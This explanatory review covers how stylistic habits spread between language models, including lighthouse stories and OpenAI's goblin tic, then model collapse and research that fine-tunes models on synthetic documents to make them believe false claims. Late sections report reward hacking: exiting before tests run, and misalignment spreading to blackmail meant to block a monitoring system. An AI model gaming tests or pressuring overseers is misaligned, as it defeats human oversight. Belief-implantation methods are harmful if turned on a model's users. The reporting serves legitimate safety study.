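Two checks would test the explanation more directly. Researchers could ask Olmo's SFT, DPO and RL checkpoints for stories and see at which stage lighthouse keepers start to dominate. They could also compare how often lighthouse keepers appear in the preferred and rejected answers of the DPO pairs. If they are equally common in both, training on the pairs would do little to make the model favour them. Hamilton and Mimno sampled only the finished model and counted only the preferred answers.

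Typicality bias could still favour the lighthouse story even though lighthouses are rare in novels. The bias depends on how likely the story was under the model at the start of preference tuning, and SFT may already have raised that likelihood. Olmo's training also relied heavily on one outside model, Qwen3 32B. Ettinger and colleagues used it to generate the preferred answers in DPO and to score answers to open-ended requests in RL. If Qwen tends to favour quiet stories about solitary craftsmen, that tendency affected Olmo at both stages.

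### What remains when other stories are off limits

Hamilton and Mimno suggest another possible explanation. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult material, which the finished model seldom writes. If training teaches a model to avoid all of that, other stories must become more likely, including inoffensive ones about lighthouse keepers. The IBM article presents this as fact, but Hamilton and Mimno call it speculation and leave it to future work.

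Avoidance alone could not make the 11 words so common. Suppose 3.8% of a model's stories contain at least one of them, as in the training data, and training only removes other stories. Training would have to remove about 99.5% of those other stories, including many harmless ones, to raise the share to 88.3%. Avoidance also can't explain why the lighthouse keeper gained so much more than the baker or the mayor, who are just as inoffensive.

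Safety training fits the tone of the stories better than their setting. Rettberg and Wigers found that the Palestinian stories mention soldiers and patrols but rarely war, and that the characters respond with marches, murals and festivals. They suspect that the filtering of training data and the averaging of many texts both contribute. Li, Zhu and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the conflict from an Olmo model's stories, which is also consistent with an effect on tone. To test the explanation directly, researchers could train one model with safety examples and one without, then compare how often lighthouses appear in their stories.

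Avoidance and a preference for familiar text don't show which training examples mattered, and neither does the tracing, which establishes only that certain words are present in the data and much more common in the output. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain Olmo without the 3,000 or so stories. If the lighthouse disappeared after that, those stories would be the cause, and if it stayed, the habit must have come from elsewhere in the data or from the base model. Replacing the keepers with, say, beekeepers would be more informative still, because it would show whether any small set of quiet stories can dominate the output.

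### Stories passed from model to model

The remaining explanation is that models learned the story from one another. Developers often train one model on another's answers, so a habit could spread between models, even across companies. IBM attributes a more specific version to Hamilton, who spoke to 404 Media. In this version, WildChat contains 166 conversations with GPT-3.5 that feature Elias in the lighthouse style, models trained on those conversations repeated the pattern, and developers then used those models to write new datasets. "It's like a virus," Hamilton said. The paper does not test this explanation.

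Names are good evidence for such copying because some are very rare in human writing. "Elara" appears in three of the 272,600 Reddit stories and hardly at all in the novels, but 108 times per million words in Olmo's post-training stories. Language models wrote most of the answers in that data, so they are the most likely source of the name. After post-training, Olmo used it 61 times as often.

Another name provides more direct evidence. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes earlier work in which Brzozowski and colleagues examined models fine-tuned on text written by Claude Sonnet. A "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" appeared in models trained on five unrelated subjects. She was Claude's default invented expert at the time, and the fine-tuned models had learned the name along with the intended material.

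Brzozowski and Chung found that each model family has its own favourite names, which suggests that copying is not the whole explanation. They asked 20 versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini for biographies of fictional experts, with 30 prompts of each kind. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the expert Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. GPT models favoured Elara Voss, using the name in up to 23% of answers. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, chose Elena Vasquez 66% of the time and often paired her with a Marcus Chen.

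Attempts to trace these names to human writing have only partly succeeded. Brzozowski and Chung cite a count by Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times across 26 book descriptions in a science-fiction dataset. That could explain a preference for the surname, but not why Gemini pairs it with "Aris".

The favourites also change between versions. The name Elena Vasquez fell from 66% in Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung think Anthropic suppressed the name deliberately, although new training data could have had the same effect. Such changes make it hard to judge the WildChat account from finished models. If the lighthouse and the name Elias spread together, a model with one should usually have the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about lighthouses more than any other model in Hamilton and Mimno's study but almost never used the name Elias. It may have learned the setting elsewhere,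 or later training may have replaced the keeper's name but not the setting.

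## How does a rewarded habit spread to other settings and later models?

Outsiders can only guess how the name Elias spread between models. OpenAI's models developed a similar habit when they began comparing all sorts of things to goblins. OpenAI was better placed to explain this one because it could inspect the rewards, training data and usage records. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) traces the habit to a reward meant for one optional setting. It also explains, with weaker evidence, how the goblins appeared for people who had never chosen that setting.

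### The Nerdy personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as recurring expressions only weakly tied to what the passage needs. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including a "sensible little goblin" and ovens that are "filthy little goblins".

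OpenAI did not find this alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase. This time the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This option added a system prompt, a standing instruction in the model's context, that told the model to be playful, wise and enthusiastic about science. The published parts of the prompt do not mention creatures.

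Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses therefore contained the remaining 33.3%, and the ratio of mentions per response was

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses, but a third of the mentions were in responses to people who had not asked for a nerdy assistant.

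A request for playful language might lead a model to mention goblins even without special training. But the mentions had increased from one version to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them.

OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because a task about fantasy games could produce more mentions of goblins and also earn higher scores for an unrelated reason. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

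That percentage counts datasets, so it does not show how large the advantage was. Answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have responded to those. This distinction matters little for how the habit spreads, because RL makes everything in a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that did not raise the score. OpenAI could have checked whether the creatures themselves raised the scores by replacing only those words and scoring the answers again, but it reports no such test.

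### Goblins without the prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

Suppose goblins first appear in 78 of every 10,000 answers under the Nerdy prompt and 1 of every 10,000 others. If both rates rise fivefold, they reach 390 and 5. Most new goblins still appear under the Nerdy prompt, but ordinary users see five times as many as before. The simplest change that would do this is an equal increase in the word's raw score under every prompt. For a rare word, adding 1.6 to the raw score multiplies the probability by $e^{1.6}$, or about five, whatever the starting probability. On this reading, training made the model more likely to mention goblins in general and hardly taught it to reserve them for nerdy conversations.

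OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. The parallel rise is good evidence for this, but another reward in the same training run could have pushed up both rates. OpenAI does not report a controlled test, which would train two copies of one model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare their ordinary answers.

Similar transfer has appeared in experiments where researchers controlled the reward. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised the gaming of coding tests, from 4.2% to 28.3%. But transfer has limits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*,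 models that learned to cheat for reward also cheated on unfamiliar kinds of task, but tests of their character found essentially no bad behaviour.

Sometimes a rewarded habit rarely appears without the prompt used in training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of cases when their training prompt contained an extra instruction. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the behaviour almost vanished. Inoculation prompting relies on this effect. Developers ask for an unwanted trait during training so that the model will not show it when nobody asks. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that traits trained this way very rarely appeared by default. But the models had still learned them, and a prompt as simple as "You are evil" could bring them out.

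The goblins spread beyond their prompt, but these traits did not. One plausible reason is that an inoculation prompt asks for the trait outright. The model can then produce the trait by following the instruction, so training needs to change its general habits less. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness, which the model could have shown in countless ways. To make goblins in particular more common, training had to change the weights, which also produce the model's ordinary answers.

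The spread of a habit also depends on the training examples that lack it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measured how far a poetic style leaked into answers to prompts that did not call for it. In the training data, 5% of the examples lacked the style. Leakage was worse when these examples all came with the same neutral prompt than when they came with the inoculation prompt. Varying the neutral prompts reduced it again. A model may therefore need examples of plain writing in many settings to learn when not to use a style, and a reward that operates only under the Nerdy prompt does not provide them.

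Even outside Nerdy, the habit depended on the setting. Just before OpenAI explained the cause, the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted Arena, a site where people compare models, which had found the creatures in its own traffic from GPT models. Yet when the post tested five versions of GPT-5 with simple questions, goblins were rare. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers, and GPT-5.5 in none of its ten. The post took this as evidence against an effect of reward training. OpenAI's audit suggests there was one, but the two findings are compatible, because the reward favoured creatures as metaphors, and a model that calls a software bug a goblin need not mention goblins in a conversation about fantasy. Ten answers per model are also too few to reliably detect a habit that appears once in a few hundred answers.

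### How the goblins reached GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI explains such increases with a feedback loop, in which the outputs of RL become training examples for SFT. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones:

| Step in the loop | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|
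| The reward favours playful answers, and some of them contain creatures | Measured: higher scores for creature outputs in 76.2% of datasets |
| Creatures become more common in the model's samples | Measured: the rate rose with and without the Nerdy prompt. That the reward caused the rise is an inference |
| Some of those samples become SFT examples | Partly checked: a search found many "goblin" and "gremlin" examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data |
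| SFT makes the habit stronger | Inferred: OpenAI reports no comparison with and without those examples |

The search of the SFT data also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many goblin examples there were or how many came from answers that had earned the Nerdy reward.

GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it could have picked up the goblin habit from its SFT data, or from the faulty reward if that was still active in its own RL. OpenAI's account doesn't distinguish between these two explanations. The parallel rise during training doesn't either, because it happened within a training run and could occur without reusing model outputs as training data.

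### What each fix could change

OpenAI made four changes, and they acted at different points:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, which took away the prompt that drew out most of the goblins but left GPT-5.4's weights as they were. If former Nerdy users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. OpenAI attributes a visible drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking to this change.
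- It removed the reward that favoured creatures. Later training runs would no longer reinforce the habit, but a model that already had it would keep it.
- It filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, to stop SFT from passing the habit on.
- For GPT-5.5, whose training had begun too early for the other remedies, it added an instruction to Codex. As Mother Jones reports, the instruction bans goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

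The instruction changes only the context. OpenAI even published a command that removes it, for users who want the creatures back.

Filtering by word may leave part of the habit in place, because a model that has learned to end explanations with a whimsical comparison can do so without any of the listed creatures. The habit might also spread through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection with it. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any list that contains anything else and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also picked up traits related to the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026)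 argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. It is therefore unclear whether subliminal learning matters in a developer's full training runs, and whimsical comparisons that get past the word filter are the more ordinary concern.

OpenAI has not published separate measurements for the last three fixes. Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence on current models up to October 1, 2026. They found that OpenAI's September note on the writing of two GPT-6 models included goals and selected examples but no overall rate for any tic.

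### What happens when models learn from models?

Researchers had studied training on model outputs before the goblins appeared, mostly under the name model collapse. The best-known experiment is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

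Rare material disappears first. A plot with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from a set of 1,000 stories about 37% of the time, and a successor that copies such a set perfectly will never produce that plot. If the copying is repeated for enough generations, only one plot remains, and each plot's chance of being the one left equals its original share. In the river town example, the ferryman has a 70% chance and the miller's daughter a 20% chance.

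The same arithmetic rules out random loss as an explanation for the goblins. Under pure copying, the expected share of each plot or word stays the same. A word that appears in one answer in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance of eventually appearing in every answer, and will usually vanish. If goblins become more common in version after version, something must be favouring them.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that Shumailov and colleagues' main setup throws away the human text after each round, whereas on the real internet new text joins the old. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, errors on the original stories increased. When the output was added to everything that came before, errors stayed level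 or fell. A larger dataset was not the explanation, since purely synthetic data of the same growing size still led to worse models. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests the value of keeping the first dataset rather than of human writing as such.)

Their mathematical model, a sequence of simple linear predictors, shows why keeping the old data helps. When new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after $n$ generations is proportional to $n$. When data accumulate, the old data dilute each new batch, and generation $i$ adds error proportional to $1/i^2$. The sum $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

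A model can lose variety even when its average error stays bounded. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, the models trained on accumulated data went on producing men and women but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. Similarly, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) found that when language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, their gender bias in guessing people's occupations generally grew before their scores on a general knowledge test dropped significantly. OpenAI also noted that no failing evaluation had pointed to the goblins.

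Later work has narrowed the dispute but not ended it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and showed that researchers could disagree about whether the same result counted as collapse. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions but still expect models to lose some rare material. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only under certain conditions. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (November 2026) derived an exact condition for a simple case, the repeated fitting of a bell curve, where collapse is avoidable even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

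### Copying a habit and selecting for it

These studies follow the whole range of a model's outputs, but testing the goblin loop requires checking whether one particular habit grows when a model trains on its own answers. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. They then trained a series of successors, each on text generated by the previous model.

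With SFT, the traits mostly persisted or faded, and rarely grew. Given enough examples, a mystical tone survived for 20 rounds at about the same strength. The superstitious trait grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples but died out with 26, and none of ten repeats with new random seeds reproduced the growth. Growth was also rare with fine-tuning on free-form documents, occurring in 12 of 270 trials. Where a trait did grow, the text usually became incoherent, in one case turning into rows of lucky emojis.

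DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues started each round from the latest weights and marked the newest model's answers as better and the original model's as worse. The traits grew reliably, often while the answers remained coherent. At first, the outputs became less predictable as the trait became stronger, so a habit can spread through a model's writing without making its texts more alike in other ways. When each round started from the original model instead, the growth mostly stopped.

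SFT on a model's own outputs therefore seems sufficient to carry goblins into GPT-5.5, but it probably doesn't explain why they increased. Roe and colleagues used small datasets and models far below OpenAI's scale, so the result may differ at that scale. Their SFT experiments also reused outputs without selecting among them. Developers usually keep the highest-scoring answers, and if answers with goblins earn a higher reward, this selection makes goblins more common.

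Suppose goblins appear in 0.1% of human texts, and the selection keeps an answer with a goblin 1.5 times as often as one without. If each new model reproduces the shares in its training data exactly, the odds of a goblin rise by half in every round. After 17 rounds, about half of all answers contain one. Mixing in unselected human text slows this down, and the eventual result depends on how much of it there is:

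| Human text in each round's data | Answers with goblins in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 20% | about 40% |
| 50% | about 0.2% |

In this example, goblins stay near their human frequency if more than a third of the text is human, and become a fixture if less is. Accumulating human data is therefore a weaker safeguard when a reward determines which outputs are reused. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) supports this with a proof that a model retrained only on selected outputs of its own converges on those with the highest reward. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) also describes mixing in real data as only a partial remedy for lost diversity, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards.

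Updating the reward can also curb a habit's growth. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) built preference data from a model's own biased outputs and retrained the reward model over five rounds. The bias grew quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth. But by then the answers were also improving less, because the biased answers had tended to be the better ones. The same could happen with goblins if the metaphors that earned high rewards appeared in the model's liveliest answers.

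Selecting one model's outputs can shape another model that trains on them, even if the second model has a different reward. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) trained two image generators over several rounds, each with its own reward. The selection for one favoured warm colours. When the other trained on those selected images, it also began to produce warm-toned pictures, although its own reward gave them low scores. If text behaves the same way, one company's model could pick up a habit from another's, such as writing about goblins or lighthouse keepers, without ever being rewarded for it.

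## Can fine-tuning install a factual account that the model then defends?

OpenAI accidentally trained its models to mention goblins, which affected their choice of comparisons more than their factual claims. Researchers have also used fine-tuning deliberately to change what a model reports as true. Their main method is synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), which trains a model on generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well models defend such claims when challenged. Their models kept arguing for plausible falsehoods through several rounds of debate, but often gave up claims that contradict basic knowledge.

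### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

One of the 24 false claims in the study is that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (about 350°F is normal) and using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla.

To install this claim, the researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. The description includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. Without these details, the documents could contradict one another on questions the claim leaves unanswered, such as whether a year on Earth would still last as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance.

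A language model then turns the description into documents. It lists types of text, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and generates ideas for specific documents of each type. It then writes, criticises and revises the documents. The main experiments used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly 300,000 times as many. Generating the 40,000 documents cost about $80 with a small Claude model.

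Slocum and colleagues put a short tag in front of every synthetic document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts. They trained the model to predict each next token, as in pretraining, but excluded the tag from the loss. In most experiments the model was Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, and they trained only added LoRA weights.

The web texts and the tag make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Without them, a model trained on a false story about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, could mention the drug even when a user asked about careers in health policy. The tag gives the model a cue for when to bring up the subject, so it can learn the claim without learning to raise it in every conversation. Even with both measures, the model mentioned the subject somewhat more often than it had before training.

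### Acting on the claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the training had done more than teach the model to memorise a sentence about ovens and repeat it when asked. They set tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. The model had to write code to run a smart oven, draft temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery, and roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. They used Claude 4 Sonnet to classify each answer as fitting the false account or the true one.

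They compared SDF with two methods that need less compute, prompting and direct weight editing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model, and they kept the most effective one. They edited the weights with AlphaEdit, which finds where a model stores the link between a subject and a fact about it, and overwrites that link. For example, an edit might change the model's stored best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

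SDF and prompting both led models to use the false claims in these tasks, though less reliably for the most absurd ones. Direct editing with AlphaEdit mostly failed. AlphaEdit works on short statements with one subject and one object, so the researchers had to break each account into dozens of fragments. A fragment such as "the amendment passed by 52%–48%" does not identify the amendment, and adding enough context to identify it made the edit less precise.

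Models applied a claim much more widely when the training documents were varied. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but changed the number of distinct instructions used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they used the claim far less in the indirect tasks. The models trained on varied documents gave the false account just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although all the documents were in English.

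### Arguing with the model

In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. One of the false claims is that voters approved it by 52% to 48%.

Slocum and colleagues told the trained model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and asked it to answer from common sense. It still gave the false result, that the amendment had passed. They then showed it an answer containing the same false result, said the answer came from another model with false beliefs, and asked it to find the error. The model objected only to a minor point, whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, and repeated that the amendment had passed. The prompted model gave the true result both times.

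Claude 4 Sonnet also argued against the claim over four turns, objecting that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law immediately. The SDF model replied that rural turnout had been unexpectedly high and that supporters had campaigned for "reasonable restrictions", both details from the invented account. The prompted model also defended the result at first, but eventually conceded that its story was full of contradictions.

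Models kept most SDF claims under these challenges, apart from some of the absurd ones, but often abandoned prompted claims. The tests may overstate how firmly the SDF models held their claims. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, so a model that became vague under pressure did not count as having given way. Also, in the published Kansas debate, the opponent attacked the story's logic without stating the real result. Search results containing the true account weakened the claims much more than argument did.

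More reasoning did little to reduce false answers. Slocum and colleagues installed six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and encouraged it in several ways to reason longer and more critically. They found almost no relationship between the amount of reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, and the rate of false answers. The model switched between the true and false positions during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one example, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but then chose 450°F as better. The model had probably had little training in using reasoning to question its own premises, so later models could do better.

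### Why plausible claims held

The 24 claims fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows:

| Class | Claims | Example | Result under challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Mostly held |
| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas approved the abortion amendment | Mostly held |
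| Subtle technical errors | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held |
| Egregious errors | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often failed |

The successes with the later events are the least impressive. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so the original model often already rated the false versions, in which the surprise never happened, as more likely. For the earlier events and the technical errors, the training had to overcome the model's existing knowledge.

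The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in two-option questions. It accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

A simple calculation shows why the starting probability could matter so much. If the documents multiply the odds of any claim by 1,000, a claim that starts at 10% ends at 99%, one that starts at 0.1% ends at 50%, and one that starts at 0.001% ends at 1%. Real training doesn't apply the same multiplier to every claim, but Slocum and colleagues fitted a curve of this general shape to their results.

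The model that had learned the false law of gravity, an egregious claim, used it to solve physics problems but correctly identified the error when asked to criticise a text stating that law. The training documents had changed its answers to one kind of question and left much of its other knowledge about gravity in place. The cake claim is also egregious, but few other facts depend on oven temperature, which may be why Qwen could defend it.

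The model generally began to adopt claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Larger numbers helped most with egregious claims, such as that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that reviewers then skip. When the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, for the same number of training steps, the rate of false answers to open questions fell from 80% to 50%.

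In four families of open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the installed claims stayed level or rose with model size. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so the trend may not extend to current systems.

### Consistency mattered more than credibility

Slocum and colleagues found that the prestige of the sources cited in a document had little effect on how much a model learned from it. They tested this by rewriting the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented but believable, or missing altogether. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the claim on some tests, but that rewriting also changed much more than the apparent authority of the text.

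Consistency had a much larger effect. Another experiment began with poor documents that sometimes contradicted the invented account, supported it only vaguely, and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Claude then revised them with different aims. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly both improved the results substantially, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

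The way training works suggests a reason. Training on a document adjusts the weights to make its words more probable. A university's name near the top probably does little to change how the model learns "450°F" further down, but a document that gives 350°F makes 450°F less probable.

The researchers also tried labelling every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version of the notice also identified the false parts. Both versions reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones, although the model could recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. A warning label alone may therefore not stop a model from learning a false story in its training data.

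One kind of framing did prevent the claims from taking hold. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations whose system prompt listed the claims, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false account. This probably worked for the same reason as inoculation prompting, where the model only has to follow an instruction. The instruction worked less well in documents than in conversations.

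### A fact supplied in the prompt

SDF needs a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would treat any fact in a marked field of its system prompt as its own knowledge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many different false facts, with the relevant fact in the marked field before each document. They then tested the model on facts not used in training.

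An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not mention the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Training had changed the weights so that the model generally relied on the marked field, but the particular fact still came from the context.

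These beliefs were weaker than those installed by ordinary SDF. The model did nearly as well as models trained on a single claim when asked about consequences and rough estimates, but it abandoned the belief more often when a user told it to reconsider and then cited authoritative sources against the claim. It also did poorly on claims about recent events, which are the easiest for ordinary SDF to install. Because the model had no memory of the period, it tended to attribute these claims to the prompt.

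Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained with ordinary SDF on a single false claim became worse at telling the difference, while the model trained with this method, on many facts in the prompt, kept most of that ability. All of the models scored about as well as the original on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

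The high rates call for some caution because the same generator produced the training facts and the main test facts, and the rates were lower on facts from two public datasets. Sutradhar and Roger also added an RL stage that penalised any mention of the prompt as a source. This raised the scores, but the model might simply have learned not to mention where the fact came from.

### An installed view that did not govern later learning

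A belief should affect how a person interprets new experience as well as what they say. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) looked for a similar effect in a model by installing a view and then training the model further.

They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a coding exercise, it might make the program exit before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can also start to misbehave in unrelated situations, such as by blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. Inoculation prompting, which here uses a prompt that describes hacking as acceptable, can prevent this spread. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether SDF could provide the same protection in advance.

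They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The set contained about 200 million tokens and was ten times the size of the one for the cake claim. Afterwards the model endorsed the view when asked directly, under hostile prompts and in debate. It also judged its own hacked solutions more favourably than the original model did.

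The researchers then applied RL with 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so hacking was the way to pass. The model became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with overall misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs for the others. If the installed view had shaped what the model learned, it should have learned to hack the tests but otherwise behaved normally. An explicit prompt during RL did prevent hacking from leading to broader misalignment.

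The documents had already raised the score on one test before RL began, but the two groups still differed when Jose and Stastny left that test out. The model trained on the documents also started hacking sooner, which might have given it more practice. However, both groups ended up hacking nearly 100% of the time, after which the training had little left to reinforce.

In another experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as preferring to judge actions by their consequences. After fine-tuning on these documents and then the same RL, the model appealed to consequences much more often in answers to ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the RL had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association that guides later training, but at this scale it cannot override a strong existing one, such as the link between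 cheating and other bad behaviour.

The documents may even have strengthened the link they were meant to break. A text arguing that hacking is harmless has to discuss hacking and the fear of misbehaviour together. One of the documents opens with the well-known demonstration in which an AI agent drove a boat in circles to collect points, and describes it as a warning. Jose and Stastny also suspect that a stronger association caused the extra misalignment, though they did not test this directly.

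Their result comes from one model, one training environment and a judgment about acceptable behaviour, so it doesn't show that a factual claim about an oven or a vote would fail in the same way. But *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), a conference abstract, reports another gap between what models say and do. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, gig work and excessive medical diagnosis changed the attitudes a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behaviour in practical tasks. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations did affect behaviour in such tasks.

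This seems to conflict with the oven code and bakery budgets, which did reflect the installed claims. The difference may be that a task about ovens needs a temperature, so a model that has learned the wrong one will use it. But an unfavourable view of factory farming does not determine any particular step in most tasks.

### What "belief" can mean here

Slocum and colleagues count a model as believing a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it under challenge, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if it believes the claim. Neither definition requires a model to have human-like conviction.

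The main rival explanation is that the model is playing a role. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that it is often unclear whether a prompt has changed a model's beliefs or only given it a role, and that fine-tuned models raise the same problem. They suggest changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changes as the supposed belief would predict. Their example is a dog that whines at the door when it wants to play. Its owner may think it needs the toilet, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, the whining is more likely to be a learned response.

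Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test on a model told to pretend the claims were true. It did well on direct questions but poorly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. They then asked questions to which a false answer could cause real harm. For two classes of claim, earlier events and subtle errors, the pretending model gave false answers much less often than the SDF model, so for these claims SDF did something that an instruction to pretend did not.

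Evidence from a model's internal activations is harder to interpret. Researchers use these activations to train a probe, a simple classifier that tells true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified claims installed by SDF as true and the real facts as false. They did much the same for claims supplied in a prompt, even though models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so this result is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

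Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a stricter probe on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had installed 20 false and 20 true claims. They tested the probe on each installed claim after training it on the other 39 and on 20 claims they had not installed. It identified most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

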